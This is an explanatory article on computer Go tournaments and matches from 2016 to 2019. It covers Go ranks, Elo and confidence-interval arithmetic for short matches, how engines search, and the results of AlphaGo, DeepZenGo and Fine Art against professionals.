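# Computer Go Tournaments from 2016 to 2019 as a Record of How Superhuman Play Spread

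## Go, its ranks and the engines that competed

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs, called engines, that play the board game Go. The first engine probably dates from 1968, and for more than forty years none could beat a professional on equal terms on a full-sized board. Then AlphaGo, an engine from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and one of the world's best players five months later. Between 2016 and 2019 other engines followed, built by technology companies, universities and people working at home. Most of the public evidence for how quickly they followed comes from tournaments between engines and matches against professionals. Understanding those results requires knowing the rules of Go, its handicaps and ranks, and something about how an engine picks a move.

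### The game and its handicaps

Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Each player tries to hold more of the board than the opponent when both pass, though many games end earlier by resignation. Chinese rules give a point for every intersection a player's stones occupy or surround. Japanese rules count surrounded empty points and captured stones instead, but the two methods usually produce the same winner.

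Black moves first, which is worth about five to seven points, so White receives compensation called komi. Komi is usually 6.5 points under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules, and the half point prevents ties. A game with normal komi and no other adjustment is called an even game.

When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board, and White gets little or no komi. The number of stones that makes a game close measures the difference in strength. *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016) traces the progress of engines by handicap. In 2008 the engine MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, needed nine stones to beat a professional. The Japanese engine Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a leading professional, with five stones and then with four in March 2012, and another top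 professional with three in June 2013.

After that the handicap hardly changed. In March 2015 the veteran champion Cho Chikun gave the French engine Crazy Stone three stones and won. That October, Zen lost an even match 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) describes engines before AlphaGo as stuck around strong amateur level for years. This is about right for the two years after 2013 but slightly understates the progress before then.

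### Ranks and ratings

Amateurs start at around 30th kyu, rise to 1st kyu, and then go from 1st to 7th dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, so a 3-dan who gives a 1-dan two stones should win half the time. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, often written 1p to 9p. Each step is worth perhaps a quarter or a third of a stone, and 1p and 9p are no more than two or three stones apart. Because 9p is the highest rank and professionals keep it as they age, it includes both the current world number one and champions decades past their best. A win over a 9-dan is therefore weak evidence of strength unless we know who the player was and when the game took place.

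The website goratings.org offers a finer measure of strength. Rémi Coulom (2015), who also wrote Crazy Stone, launched it in July 2015 by applying Whole-History Rating to go4go.net, a large database of professional games. The method re-estimates each player's strength over an entire career whenever new results come in. It reports strength on the Elo scale, where only differences matter. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to win a share of their games equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In August 2015 Iyama Yuta led Yamashita Keigo, another top Japanese professional, by 104 points, which gives an expected share of 64.5%. This was close to his actual record against Yamashita, which was 61% of all their games by one count and 69% of those since 2012 by another.

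Ratings at the top of the list are close. In Coulom's first version, Park Jungwhan of South Korea led with 2,680 points, Ke Jie of China had 2,665, and the fourteenth player had 2,540. By the formula, the top player could expect to beat the fourteenth only about 69 times in 100. Lee Sedol, soon to be AlphaGo's most famous opponent, was seventh on 16 July and third on 20 July, after an update added newer games. These players are hard to rank, but an engine that beats them in nine out of ten even games is well outside the human range.

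Separate Elo lists have different zero points, so a rating that DeepMind calculated for AlphaGo cannot be compared directly with a professional's rating on goratings.org. In January 2017 Coulom removed AlphaGo and DeepZenGo, the successor to Zen, from the site because he considered each new version of an engine a different player. From then on the list ranked only humans.

### How the engines work

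The strong engines of these years combine a neural network with a tree search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then tests the moves by looking ahead in a series of playouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how each playout starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, repeating this at each position it reaches. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already examined beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of playouts that have already gone through it. A move with a high P is therefore explored early, but its bonus shrinks as N grows, so later playouts depend more on its results.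 When a playout reaches a new position, the engine runs the network on it once and updates the averages back along the path. In a match, the engine plays the move with the most playouts.

Much of an engine's strength comes from the search. In DeepMind's tests, the network of AlphaGo Zero, the version from that paper, had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first suggestion and 5,185 with the search added. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a paper on an engine that Facebook built along the same lines, found that doubling the number of playouts still added about 200 Elo to the finished network. Faster hardware allows more playouts, so an engine's strength in a tournament always depends on both the program and the machine running it.

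A Go network can learn from human games or from games against itself, and the first AlphaGo used both. Its developers first trained one network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play. They used self-play games to train a second network to predict the winner. AlphaGo also judged positions partly by playing them out to the end with fast, rough moves, a method taken from older engines.

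AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. It had the rules and a network with random settings, and so its first games were nonsense. For every move it ran a search of 1,600 playouts, and the search, even with a poor network, usually found better moves than the network's own first choice. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's forecast of it. The second term is small when the network's move probabilities p are close to π, the share of playouts the search gave each move. The last term discourages extreme values in the network's settings θ. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and those searches supplied better training targets. This cycle repeated through 4.9 million games in about three days.

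DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games alone, so the two training methods can be compared directly. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours of training. Other developers therefore no longer needed a collection of expert games, although they did need an enormous amount of computing.

### AlphaGo's milestones

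AlphaGo's public results came first at nearly every stage, and they supply the dates against which to measure everyone else.

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in London between 5 and 9 October 2015. According to the report of the referee, Toby Manning, included in Diamond's insert, AlphaGo won the first game by 1.5 points and the other four by resignation. The two also played five faster games in the afternoons, which AlphaGo won by only 3–2, according to the University of Alberta's *computer go* timeline. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who studied the formal games, still doubted that AlphaGo could play the world's best. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported a 99.8% winning rate against other engines. But beating Fan Hui was not quite enough to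 show that AlphaGo had reached professional level, if that means competitive results in even games against active professionals of title-winning strength.

**March 2016.** AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes the fifth, played on 15 March, as a close fight that AlphaGo won after 280 moves. The match established that AlphaGo played at professional level. Superhuman level is a stricter standard, requiring good evidence that an engine would win well over half of its even games against the best humans. A player exactly as good as Lee would score 4–1 or better in about 19% of such matches.

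**December 2016 to January 2017.** A new version of AlphaGo, playing online as Magister and Master, won all 60 of its games against leading professionals. *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs* (Morris, 2017) lists Ke Jie among the players it beat. The games were unofficial and fast, and the pace probably favoured the machine. But an engine with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than once in 500 attempts, so the result is very strong evidence of superhuman play, at least at that speed.

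AlphaGo next played a slower three-game match against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, at a summit held in Wuzhen, China, from 23 to 27 May 2017. It clinched the match by winning the second game on 25 May, according to Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017). It also won the third game. On the last day of the summit, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that AlphaGo would retire from competition. They promised one more paper, which they hoped other developers would use to build strong engines of their own.

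*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) presented the engine of that name on 18 October 2017. After three days of training, Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. DeepMind rated the version that played Fan Hui at 3,144, Lee Sedol's opponent at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and Zero at 5,185. The 327-point gap between Zero and Master corresponds to an expected win rate of 87% for Zero, close to the actual 89%. Master and Zero also used less hardware than the earlier versions. In these tests, the Fan Hui version ran on 176 graphics processors and the Lee Sedol version on 48 of Google's own AI chips, while Master and Zero each used a single machine with four of those chips.

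AlphaGo entered none of the tournaments covered below, so it can be compared with later engines only through games against human opponents or through DeepMind's published figures.

### The other engines

An engine counts as open here if anyone can download both its code and its trained network. Some closed engines, like Zen and Crazy Stone, were on sale to the public.

| Engine | Developer | Country | Status |
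|---|---|---|---|
| Zen / DeepZenGo | Yoji Ojima; from 2016 with the internet company Dwango | Japan | Closed |
| Crazy Stone | Rémi Coulom | France | Closed |
| DarkForest | Facebook AI Research | United States | Open |
| Fine Art | Tencent AI Lab | China | Closed |
| CGI | National Chiao Tung University | Taiwan | Closed |
| DolBaram | Lim Jaebum | South Korea | Closed |
| AQ | Yu Yamaguchi | Japan | Open |
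| Golaxy | Shenke Technology, with a team from Tsinghua University | China | Closed |
| PhoenixGo | Tencent's WeChat team | China | Open |
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | Belgium; volunteers worldwide | Open |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook AI Research | United States | Open |
| HanDol | NHN | South Korea | Closed |
| KataGo | David Wu | United States | Open |

The thirteen engines were not all developed independently. Tencent and Facebook each account for two, and some later engines used code or data that others had published.

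### The events

The oldest series in the record is the UEC Cup, which the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo has held since 2007. Wikipedia's *Computer Go UEC Cup* describes the usual format as a preliminary in which engines with similar scores play each other, followed by a knockout among sixteen. The leading engines then played exhibition games against a professional, with the handicap set in advance. Those games are some of the best evidence for the earlier part of the period.

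The university ended the series after the tenth cup in March 2017. Igo & Shogi Channel's *AI RYUSEI 2018* (2018) presents AI Ryusei, which the Japanese television channel organised with the university, as the official successor. The UEC Cup returned with new sponsors in December 2019. Meanwhile, China had begun to host its own world competitions, which had several organisers and English names that vary between reports.

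| Event | Host or place | Dates, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| UEC Cup | University of Electro-Communications, Tokyo | 19–20 March 2016; 18–19 March 2017; 14–15 December 2019 |
| UEC Cup exhibition games against a professional | University of Electro-Communications, Tokyo | March 2016; March 2017 |
| AI Ryusei | Igo & Shogi Channel, Tokyo | December 2017; 15–16 December 2018 |
| World AI Go Open | Ordos, then Rizhao, China | August 2017; August 2019 |
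| World AI Go Tournament | Fuzhou, China | April 2018 |
| Tencent World AI Go Competition | Tencent, China | Summer 2018 |

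## What game results can say about playing strength

The only way to measure a Go engine's strength is to have it play. Strength here means expected score, the share of games an engine would win in the long run against a named opponent under named conditions. The conditions include the engine's version, its hardware, the time limit and the komi, and changing any of them can change the score. A match provides only a few games, which can give a misleading estimate of that share. The archived article *Computer Go* reports that in 2014 Crazy Stone won the first game of an even match against the amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut by 1.5 points but lost the match.

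### From scores to Elo

An Elo difference is an expected score written another way. Solving the rating formula, E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), for d gives the lead in points that corresponds to an expected score of E:

d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

| Expected score | Elo lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 80% | 241 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 98% | 676 |

As a win rate approaches 100%, each further percentage point corresponds to a larger Elo difference. Going from 50% to 60% takes 70 Elo points, while going from 90% to 98% takes 294. An engine that wins 98 games out of 100 has a lead of 676 points, and one more win would make it 798. A perfect score has no Elo value, because the formula gives infinity. Lopsided matches therefore show that a gap is large but don't measure its size well.

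### How much a short match proves

Suppose an engine has the same chance p of winning every game, and no game affects the next. It then wins n games in a row with probability pⁿ. If p is small, a clean sweep would be a freak result, so a sweep is evidence that p is not small. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce the sweep less than 2.5% of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.025 gives the lowest value that survives:

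p = 0.025^(1/n)

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) gives the same formula for the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard 95% range for an unknown probability. The figure is 2.5% rather than 5% because the method allows for error in both directions.

| Straight wins | Lower bound on expected score | Same bound in Elo |
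|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | −154 |
| 5 | 48% | −15 |
| 6 | 54% | +28 |
| 7 | 59% | +64 |
| 10 | 69% | +140 |
| 20 | 83% | +277 |
| 60 | 94% | +479 |

A sweep must last at least six games for its bound to exceed 50%. If two players were equal, a given side would win 5–0 in one match out of 32 (3.1%), just above the cut-off, and 6–0 in one out of 64 (1.6%), which is below it. A 3–0 win, the score of many show matches, is compatible with the winner being 150 points weaker.

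The choice of method matters for short matches. Hofer and Held point out that Clopper-Pearson is conservative, meaning its ranges are wider than necessary. They prefer two alternatives when all values of p matter equally. The Wilson interval puts the lower bound above 50% after four straight wins. The other method, which assumes beforehand that every value of p is equally likely, needs five. By 20 wins, all three methods give 83% or 84%. Clopper-Pearson suits this record because it is cautious, and real games break the assumptions behind all three.

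A single loss widens the range a great deal. After a 4–1 win, the lower limit L is the chance at which four or more wins out of five would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit U is the chance at which four or fewer would:

5L⁴(1 − L) + L⁵ = 0.025, so L ≈ 28%

1 − U⁵ = 0.025, so U ≈ 99.5%

AlphaGo's score against Lee Sedol is consistent with an engine clearly weaker than Lee and with one that would have beaten Lee 99 times in 100. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) notes that researchers usually judge game-playing systems by their win rate against professionals. It describes this as a rough measure when the tests are few, which understates the uncertainty in a five-game match.

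Measuring a small gap in strength takes hundreds of games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports a 400-game match between KataGo and ELF OpenGo, with 1,600 playouts a move on each side. KataGo won 239 games, just under 60%, which gives it a lead of 69 Elo with an error margin of plus or minus 36. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it would have taken 1,600 games. No tournament between 2016 and 2019 had any two engines play each other close to that many times.

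The games in a match also may not be independent. A professional who loses the first game may try something reckless in the second, or may have found a flaw that wins the third. Two engines can repeat the same moves from one game to the next. In a separate set of tests, Wu added randomness to the first 20 turns to vary the openings. Without such a step, ten games between engines may provide much less evidence than ten independent games would.

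### Hardware, clocks and rules

The arithmetic above assumes fixed conditions, but conditions varied from event to event. Hardware probably had the largest effect. Tian and colleagues estimated that each doubling of playouts adds about 200 Elo. They matched the finished ELF OpenGo against itself, with one side searching twice as much as the other, at sizes from 800 to 25,600 playouts a move. Self-play may exaggerate the gain, since the larger search covers every line the smaller one covers, so they repeated the test between an earlier network and the final one. They again found a gain of about 200 Elo.

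The gain of 200 Elo per doubling of speed is only approximate. If it held at every doubling, a machine eight times as fast would add 600 Elo, and the engine would beat an identical copy on the slower machine 97% of the time. The side with more playouts won 80–90% of its games as White but only 55–75% as Black, and as Black its advantage almost disappeared in the largest searches.

"Equal hardware" can mean that two engines get the same number of playouts or the same number of seconds, and a larger network needs more seconds for each playout. Wu had this problem with Leela Zero, whose final network had twice as many blocks of layers as ELF OpenGo's. Comparing the two at 1,600 playouts each favoured Leela Zero because it ignored the larger network's extra computing. KataGo led ELF OpenGo by 69 Elo at equal playouts and by 81 and 96 in two matches at equal time, but the margins of error were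 about 36, so the true lead could easily be the same in all three cases.

Time limits affect people and engines differently. Halving an engine's time halves its playouts, which by the figure above lowers its rating by about 200 Elo. The effect on a professional is harder to know. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* gives each player's time as an hour plus three 30-second overtime periods in the formal games, and only the overtime periods in the informal games. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2, but this is poor evidence that faster play helped Fan. If AlphaGo's two losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in the informal set two times in nine. The match is no evidence about later engines, which played far better in the same amount of time.

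Komi and rules cause smaller problems. Tian and colleagues suggest that the difference between White and Black in their experiment comes from the 7.5-point komi, which seems to put Black at a real disadvantage at that level. In a three-game match, one player gets White twice, so the colours can affect the result. The rules matter more for an engine that cannot adapt to them. According to Wu, almost all the major engines built on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, worked with only one set of rules and one board size. An engine that assumes a komi of 7.5 may, as White, play for a half-point win that is a half-point loss under a komi of 6.5.

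### Errors, draws and absentees

Engines also lose games for reasons unrelated to Go. In many events a person enters the engine's moves and can click on the wrong point. Connections drop and programs crash. Misclicks and unequal hardware both make the results of Tencent's 2018 competition harder to interpret. A steady error rate also limits the gap that results can show. An engine that loses one game in 20 this way, but would otherwise never lose, appears to be only 512 Elo ahead.

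Knockout tournaments add the luck of the draw. In a sixteen-engine knockout, which has four rounds, a favourite with an 80% chance of winning each game wins the title only 41% of the time if each round is a single game. Even at 90%, it wins the title 66% of the time. Playing the best of three helps, since an 80% favourite then wins each round 90% of the time. Second place is even less informative, because in a random draw the second-best engine lands in the favourite's half of the bracket 7 times in 15, and the two then cannot meet in the final. A league, in which everyone plays everyone, avoids this problem but usually allows only a game or two for each pair.

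A tournament win also doesn't show how the winner compares with engines that didn't enter. AlphaGo never entered, and the other leading engines sometimes didn't. A list of champions therefore shows only the best engines among the entrants, and anyone using the tournament record has to check which engines were missing.

### Results that run in a circle

Engines that never met can be ranked through a common opponent. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Elo adds the two 241-point leads and predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. This method assumes that strength is a single quantity. If it is, the Elo differences around any circle of players, from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero.

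Game results can form a cycle in which each of three engines beats one of the others and loses to the other. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from DeepMind's original AlphaGo tests. A version of AlphaGo using the value network, which forecasts the winner, beat a version using the policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of their games. The policy version beat Zen every time, but Zen beat the value version in 60% of their games. Elo ratings calculated from the results of eight engines predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. An organiser who had seen only two of the pairings would have predicted the wrong winner of the third with some confidence. Both AlphaGo versions were incomplete by design, so such cycles may be less common among full-strength engines.

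*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes a milder criticism. It argues that real games are mostly transitive but not additive. If A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C, but the size of A's advantage over C can't be worked out from the other two results. If so, a chain of results can rank engines without measuring the gaps between them. Ratings built from a long chain of an engine's own versions are especially unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo's rating kept rising as long as each network beat the one just before it, even during a stretch of training when another rating method showed the engine getting worse. Comparing more versions along the way inflated the rating further.

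After the tournaments covered here, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe when it is about to be captured. The program won 72% of its games even when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, far more than it needs to beat any human in normal play. Yet the program loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the results form a circle. Human experts have since learned the method and used it to beat several top engines.

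"Superhuman" here means that an engine wins nearly every game against the best professionals of its day. Such an engine may still have a weakness that a much weaker player could exploit after being told about it.

### What handicap games add

When one player wins every even game, the results give a minimum for the gap in strength but no maximum. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that played Lee Sedol implies a gap of at least 570 Elo, and a thousand more wins would only raise that minimum. Handicap stones solve this by making the games close. If an engine wins about half its games while giving two stones, the gap is about two stones, though that estimate could be too high or too low.

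Handicap stones also help measure engines that are weaker than their opponents. Before 2015, developers would have learned almost nothing from an even match against a top professional, because their engines would have lost every game. They could still gauge an engine's strength from wins with a four-stone handicap, such as Crazy Stone's over the Japanese 9-dan Yoshio Ishida in 2013.

A win while giving stones is also stronger evidence than an even win, because the engine would presumably have been at least as likely to win without the handicap. Any 3–0 score puts a lower bound of 29%, or −154 Elo, on the winner's chance of winning a game. In even games, that falls well short of showing that the winner is the stronger player. If the engine won all three games while giving two stones, the same bound applies to the handicap game. If the two stones are worth as little as 200 Elo, the bound for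 an even game becomes +46 Elo, or 57%, which is enough to show that the engine is stronger.

That calculation needs an Elo value for a stone, and there is no good estimate. A stone is worth about one amateur rank, but the European Go Federation's ratings imply that a 1st kyu beats a 2nd kyu 71% of the time, a lead of about 160 Elo by the formula above, while the American Go Association's imply 83%, or about 280 Elo. A stone is probably worth more between stronger players, who are better at turning a small advantage into a win. The figure of 200 Elo for two stones is therefore deliberately low.

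Converting in the other direction, from Elo to stones, gives odd results. In the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018), the user Oza reasoned that Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were perhaps three stones and 600 Elo apart, which makes a stone worth 200 Elo. Oza then estimated the gap between the best human, at about 3,600 on DeepMind's scale, and AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185, as about nine stones (the division gives nearer eight), but found even half of that hard to believe. In the same thread, seberle quotes another user, Uberdude, who compared the conversion to "converting apples to volts". Uberdude's example was Leela Zero, which decisively beat the Korean professional Hajin Lee in an even game and when giving her two stones. A human who won like that would have been expected to win at three stones too, but Leela Zero began to play silly moves and lost easily.

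The collapse may occur because an engine trained only on even games starts a three-stone game with a forecast close to certain defeat. Every move then gets almost the same low estimate, which gives the search little basis for choosing between them. So a loss at a high handicap may show that an engine is bad at handicap games, not that it has reached the limit of its even-game strength. Wins do not have this problem, so they deserve more weight than losses.

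### When an engine reached a standard

The date on which an engine first demonstrates a given strength in public is the latest date by which it could have reached that strength. An engine that passes some standard in a public match in March may have been strong enough since November. It may have had no earlier chance to show this, because annual tournaments are months apart and a match against a top professional requires a sponsor, a fee and a willing opponent.

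The delay matters when comparing two engines. If the leader reached the standard at time a₁ and showed it after a wait of w₁, and the follower did the same at a₂ after w₂, then the gap between their demonstrations is

(a₂ − a₁) + (w₂ − w₁)

The first bracket is the real gap, and the second is the difference in waiting times, which can be positive or negative. A company that tests its engine in secret for six months and a volunteer project that publishes every new network will wait very different lengths of time. So when two demonstrations are a few months apart, there may be no real gap, or the real order may even be reversed.

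Earlier losses can help set the opposite limit, though not a firm one. Zen's 3–1 loss to Dickhut in October 2015 suggests that it was still below professional level. But one win in four games is consistent with a true chance of winning each game as high as 81%, and Zen would have played at a different strength on a faster machine.

Looking for the earliest success also makes it easier to mistake luck for strength. If ten engines, each exactly as strong as its professional opponent, played six games apiece, the chance that at least one would win all six is 15%. Someone recording only first successes would count that sweep as a breakthrough. A demonstration is more convincing when later results agree with it.

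### The two tests

An engine counts as professional level if it has won about 30% or more of at least three even games against active professionals who were winning or contending for major titles at the time. The threshold comes from Coulom's first list of human rankings, in which the fourteenth-best player in the world could expect to score 31% against the best. The test is lenient because it uses the raw score, since requiring statistical certainty would rule out nearly every match ever played. An engine can pass by winning one game out of three, although its true chance of winning a game could then be anywhere from 1% to 91%, so a pass on so few games needs support from other results.

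The superhuman test is stricter, requiring the lower bound on the engine's expected score in even games against the best human players to be above 50%. Six straight wins are enough, as are eight wins in nine games or ten in twelve. The engine needs a better record against weaker opponents. The fourteenth player on Coulom's list was 140 Elo behind the first, so six straight wins over someone of that rank would not be enough, but ten would be just enough. Wins at a handicap also count, with each stone cautiously valued at 100 Elo. Fast games count too, but passing the test in them shows superhuman play only at that speed.

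Some engines never played enough games against people to pass directly. Their lopsided wins over engines that have passed can serve as indirect evidence, provided the hardware was comparable. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo as superhuman partly because it beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. An indirect pass is weaker than one earned against humans because results can form circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

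The tests support the earlier judgements about AlphaGo. It first showed professional strength against Lee Sedol, and first showed superhuman strength in fast games when its Master version won 60 games online. The 3–0 win over Ke Jie, played at a slower pace, would not pass the tests by itself and is convincing mainly because of the 60 earlier wins.

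## When other engines reached professional level

On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, the top two engines from that month's UEC Cup each received three handicap stones against Kobayashi Koichi, a Japanese 9-dan whose best years were in the 1980s and 1990s. Zen won by 4.5 points and DarkForest lost by resignation. The games were part of the Densei-sen, the exhibition that followed the cup every year. According to *Densei matches*, a results page at the Dutch research institute CWI, each side had 30 minutes and then 30 seconds a move.

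Neither game counts towards the test for professional level, which requires a score of about 30% in at least three even games against title contenders. But they show how far behind AlphaGo the other engines were. In the first four years of the Densei-sen, the engines took three or four handicap stones in every game and won four of the eight.

### From three stones to two

Zen played more professionals in 2016 than any other engine except Tencent's Fine Art, which played online. The website computer-go.info, which records games between engines and people, lists eight handicap games for Zen that year.

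| Date (2016) | Opponent | Stones | Zen's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Ida Atsushi 8p | 4 | Won |
| 23 March | Kobayashi Koichi 9p | 3 | Won |
| 7 June | Takemiya Yoko 6p | 2 | Won |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 2 | Lost |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 3 | Won |
| 26 July | Chou Ping-Chiang 6p | 2 | Won |
| 27 July | Cho Hye-yeon 9p | 2 | Won |
| 23 August | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 2 | Lost |

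Zen won three of the five two-stone games, which suggests it was a little less than two stones weaker than these opponents. The opponents were not the best in the world. A user in the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* gave Cho Hye-yeon's world rank on goratings.org as 270th and Takemiya's as 766th. Zen was at a disadvantage in the August game, though, because it played on a server with no graphics card and without its value network.

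The other engines did worse. Crazy Stone lost an even game to Hajin Lee in June. At a conference in Vancouver in July, CGI won one of its three two-stone games against professionals, and DarkForest lost both of its games. On 4 August, DarkForest received three stones against Andy Liu, a 1-dan professional, and lost.

By September Zen, playing as Zen19K2, had reached 9-dan, the top rank on the online Go server KGS. KGS ranks players by their results against other users, few of whom are title contenders, so the rank shows only that Zen had become stronger than nearly all amateurs. Its formal match against Lukas Krämer, a 6-dan amateur, supports this. Zen won 3–1 in the challenge series in which it had lost to Franz-Josef Dickhut the year before.

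### DeepZenGo against Cho Chikun

The first real test was a match of three even games between DeepZenGo and Cho Chikun, scheduled for 19, 20 and 23 November 2016 in an announcement from Japan's main professional association (Nihon Ki-in, *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo*, 2016). The games used Japanese rules and a komi of 6.5. Each side had two hours, followed by three one-minute overtime periods, as in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

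Cho won 2–1. *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* (Lisy, 2016) describes the games for the European Go Federation. In the first, Cho chose an unfamiliar opening as Black. DeepZenGo handled it well and led for most of the game, but lost after a mistake in the endgame. It won the second by killing a large group of Cho's. It fell behind early in the third and never quite caught up.

Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan who commented on the match, told the American Go E-Journal that Cho had a chance to save the group that died in the second game and win. He said both sides made mistakes in the final fight.

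Hideki Kato, one of DeepZenGo's developers, resigned the third game on its behalf when its displayed estimate of its winning chances was around 60%. Some users of the forum thread *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)* thought that the position was still playable and that DeepZenGo could have won the match 2–1. Later in the thread, the user idontgetit reported that the engine's actual estimate was 50.1% and falling, and that its estimates were usually too high. Ke Jie and another Chinese professional, Tang Weixing, played out several continuations and found no way for DeepZenGo to win, so the result should probably stand.

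Winning one game in three is enough for the test, but this match falls just short because the test also requires an opponent who was winning or contending for major titles at the time. Cho, who was 60, was not. Lisy writes that many people considered Cho the best player in the world in the 1980s, and that by the time of the match Cho was no longer the best in Japan but still played at a top professional level.

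Redmond rated DeepZenGo's play more highly than the score alone would justify. In the American Go E-Journal's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen 2-1; Michael Redmond’s Commentary* (2016), he described it as "playing at a pro level" and approaching the AlphaGo of March 2016. It was good in the opening and in open areas that even top professionals find hard to judge, but it made local mistakes. His opinion deserves some weight because an expert who follows three whole games sees hundreds of moves, while the score contains only three results.

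DeepZenGo also reached this level on modest hardware. According to computer-go.info, it ran on one machine with 44 processor cores and four graphics cards. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and, by DeepMind's figures, 176 graphics cards, though computer-go.info lists 48. DeepZenGo's cards were newer, so the difference in computing power was smaller than the counts suggest, but it was still large.

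After the match, Zen beat Ha Yongil, a 6-dan professional, in one even game at 30 seconds a move on a machine with a single graphics card. It then played anyone who challenged it on KGS, with mixed results. Users of the thread *Zen vs Yonil Ha 6p (and you can play against it in KGS now)* followed its games with the Korean professional Kim Seungjun, known as Blackie. Zen won the first three, Kim's side won the next three, and Zen won two more. One user, Uberdude, wondered whether Kim was learning how to beat it. Computer-go.info warns that people who keep playing the same engine can find its weaknesses and improve their results enormously. An anonymous player called GodMoves also beat Zen three times while playing very quickly, once after opening in the centre of the board, which is normally a poor first move. Some people suspected that GodMoves was AlphaGo, but Uberdude thought it was a strong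 human making fun of the engine.

By the end of November 2016, DeepZenGo could beat professionals in even games, but strong players could also beat it repeatedly. It was probably close to professional level, but the public results don't show whether it was above or below.

### Fine Art on the Fox server

Meanwhile in China, Tencent was testing a stronger engine, Fine Art, on Fox, a large online Go server it owns. The fullest account comes from the technology site Synced (2017), which interviewed the team's leader, Liu Yongsheng.

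Liu's first demonstration version, on 4 March 2016, played at about 5th kyu, the level of an ordinary club player. By the end of June Fine Art had passed amateur 6-dan. In August it began playing on Fox under a pseudonym, and on 23 August it beat a professional for the first time. On 4 September, under a second pseudonym, it won eight games in a row against the professional Ko Reibun, who was playing as tby. Neither Synced nor the news site Quartz gives these early pseudonyms, though Quartz mentions several changes of name. From 1 November it played as Jueyi, the Chinese name that Tencent translates as Fine Art.

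The results from that month matter most:

- **2 November:** beat Jiang Weijie, a former world champion.
- **19 November:** won one game and lost one against Ke Jie, the world number one.
- **28 November:** won five games and lost one against Park Junghwan, the top-ranked South Korean.

Fine Art then improved further. Synced reports that it won around 90% of its games against national and world champions after 14 February 2017, and Quartz reports that it beat Ke ten times in a row after an update that month. By 9 March it had won 406 of 534 games (76%) against opponents who included more than 100 well-known players.

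These opponents easily meet the standard. In November, Fine Art won six of eight games against Ke and Park combined. The Clopper-Pearson method used above gives a lower bound of 35% on its expected score, so the result passes the 30% threshold even after allowing for luck. No other engine except AlphaGo came close to this result in 2016.

But all of these games were online and apparently fast. When Fine Art played in Tokyo in March 2017, the forum user pookpooi (2017) noted in *Ichiriki Ryo 7p will play against bots JueYi and DeepZenGo* that the program had never before played a human at a normal time limit. Rémi Coulom, quoted in *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018), said that the faster pace of online games favours the computer, but he still expected online results to correlate strongly with results in serious tournaments.

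Fine Art's 75% score corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, and the 30% threshold to a deficit of 147, so slower games would have to shift the balance by 338 points towards the humans before Fine Art fell below the threshold. That is a large shift, but it can't be ruled out, because nobody has a good measurement of how much professionals gain from extra time.

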